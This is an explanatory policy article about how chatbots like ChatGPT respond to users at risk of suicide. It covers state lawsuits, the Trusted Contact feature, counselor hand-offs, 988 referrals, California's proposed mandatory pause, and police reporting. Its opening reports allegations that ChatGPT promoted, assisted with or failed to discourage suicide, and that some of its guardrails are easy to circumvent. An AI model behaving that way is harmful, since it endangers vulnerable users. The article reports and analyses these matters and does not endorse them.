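On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main allegation is again that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. The states also allege that ChatGPT promoted, assisted with or failed to discourage suicide, and some say certain guardrails are easy to circumvent. Holly Wilcox has made the same criticism of Trusted Contact, but Bernard and Hendrix don't report that any state singled out the feature.

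In response to a lawsuit by eight states, OpenAI said that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), an article from the newsletter Platformer. The company listed parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections as existing safeguards. The statement quoted in the article doesn't mention Trusted Contact, perhaps because the states emphasize harm to children.

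Consumer protection cases like these depend on whether what a company told people was true. A hard-to-find feature isn't deceptive in itself, but it could become part of such a case if OpenAI presented Trusted Contact as protecting people at risk in general while knowing that very few of them had it. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has done this.

### A counselor in the conversation

Wilcox proposes having a trained counselor join the conversation, which would put the first responsibility on the company and a crisis service. This would reach people who have nobody to name as a trusted contact, and a frightened friend would not have to judge how serious the danger is.

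The main cost is staff. Half an hour with a counselor for each of the 1.35 million users a week in NPR's August estimate would take 675,000 hours a week. If each counselor could spend 25 hours a week in conversation, the service would need 27,000 counselors, working in many languages, or 2,700 if only one user in ten accepted the offer.

False alarms could again raise the number of counselors needed. If OpenAI offered a counselor to all 10.3 million people flagged in the earlier example of a 99 percent accurate detector, and one in ten accepted, it would need about 20,600 counselors. Human review before the offer would reduce that number but also make the person wait. People who weren't in danger would probably decline more often than people who were.

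Someone who confided in a chatbot because no human was listening may also feel ambushed when a counselor appears. ChatGPT could avoid this by first asking whether the user wants a trained counselor to join now, and letting them accept or refuse with one tap. Unlike with Trusted Contact, users wouldn't need to set this up in advance, though some of the people in greatest danger would still refuse.

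The evidence for letting a counselor join a ChatGPT conversation is indirect. Hospital programs with follow-up calls had promising results in adults, but their patients were already in contact with professionals. OpenAI and 988 could start with a small trial in the United States, comparing how many people talk to a counselor when one can join the conversation with how many do when ChatGPT only gives a phone number.

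### Referrals and pauses

A direct link to the 988 lifeline would cost companies much less. ChatGPT already refers users to helplines, and a button that opened a call or text would save them a step, but someone in distress would still have to decide to use it.

California's reports will make this hard to judge because they count referrals, not the calls that follow. Suppose one company issues 5 million referrals and 1 percent lead to a call, while another issues 1 million and 10 percent do. The second company would connect twice as many people (100,000 versus 50,000) but look one-fifth as active in the state's data.

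Google, Anthropic, Meta and Character.AI must follow the same state laws if their chatbots meet those laws' definitions. An adult who mentions suicide to a covered chatbot in California should get at least a referral. Character.AI said in October 2024 that certain phrases about suicide would bring up a message directing users to a lifeline. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that its Claude app would show a banner with sources of help when software detected a possible risk. These messages require no setup and share nothing with the user's friends. Like ChatGPT's own helpline message, however, they work only if the user responds.

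A California bill, AB 1988, would have gone further by interrupting the conversation. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) describes a mandatory pause and a referral to 988 after two "credible crisis expressions" within 72 hours. The board's staff recommended supporting the bill, which Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services sponsored. It had passed the Assembly and reached the state Senate by 21 May 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1988* (2026).

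Under that rule, a man who told a chatbot on Monday evening and again on Wednesday evening that he wanted to die would trigger a pause, but he wouldn't if he waited until Friday to say it again. A pause could stop a conversation that was making him worse, but it could also leave him alone at midnight or teach him not to mention suicide next time. It would be easier to justify if a counselor were available as soon as the chatbot stopped.

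### Calling the police

Police or paramedics can go to someone's home, which a helpline or a friend in another city can't do. Some state proposals list emergency reporting to law enforcement as a possible response to self-harm, according to Gluck and Fryc. As of August 2025, OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police.

Seven lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, may put pressure on that policy. The families allege that OpenAI flagged the shooter's account for gun violence but failed to report it to the authorities, according to Michigan Public (2026). The argument for overriding privacy is much stronger in those cases because they concern danger to other people. But if the families win, companies may start reporting suicidal users too, as a precaution.

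Sending the police to flagged users would probably be a mistake as a general rule. If the earlier example applied to all 900 million of OpenAI's users, about 900,000 people a week would still be wrongly flagged after human review. An unexpected visit from armed officers can be terrifying and sometimes dangerous, which is much worse than an awkward, unnecessary call from a friend. People who knew a chatbot might send the police would also have a strong reason to hide their thoughts from it.

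In 2017, Facebook began a more limited version, using software to look for signs of suicide risk in posts. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in November 2018 that the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in a year. The figure shows that a company can do this on a large scale, but not how many of those people were in danger or how they fared afterwards.

The *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), model legislation from the privacy group EPIC, would bar companies from giving law enforcement access to chats without a proper warrant. Getting a warrant takes time, so the rule would need a narrow exception for immediate threats to life. With that exception, it would be a reasonable default for adults.

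### Requiring a visible offer

A state could also require companies with a feature like Trusted Contact to show it to every adult at sign-up. Users would choose their own contact and could decline to name one. This would address part of Wilcox's objection, because users would no longer have to discover the feature themselves, though they would still have to find a willing friend.

Nobody has shown that Trusted Contact prevents suicide, so legislators would be acting on little evidence. A rule that applied only to companies with such a feature could discourage others from building one, or lead OpenAI to drop its own. A rule that applied to every chatbot would avoid that problem but force small companies to monitor private conversations and hire reviewers.

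Requiring companies to publish figures would be a safer first step. EPIC's bill would make them publish key safety metrics. California could amend SB 243 so that the yearly reports include how many adults have an active trusted contact, how many notifications the company sent and how long they took.
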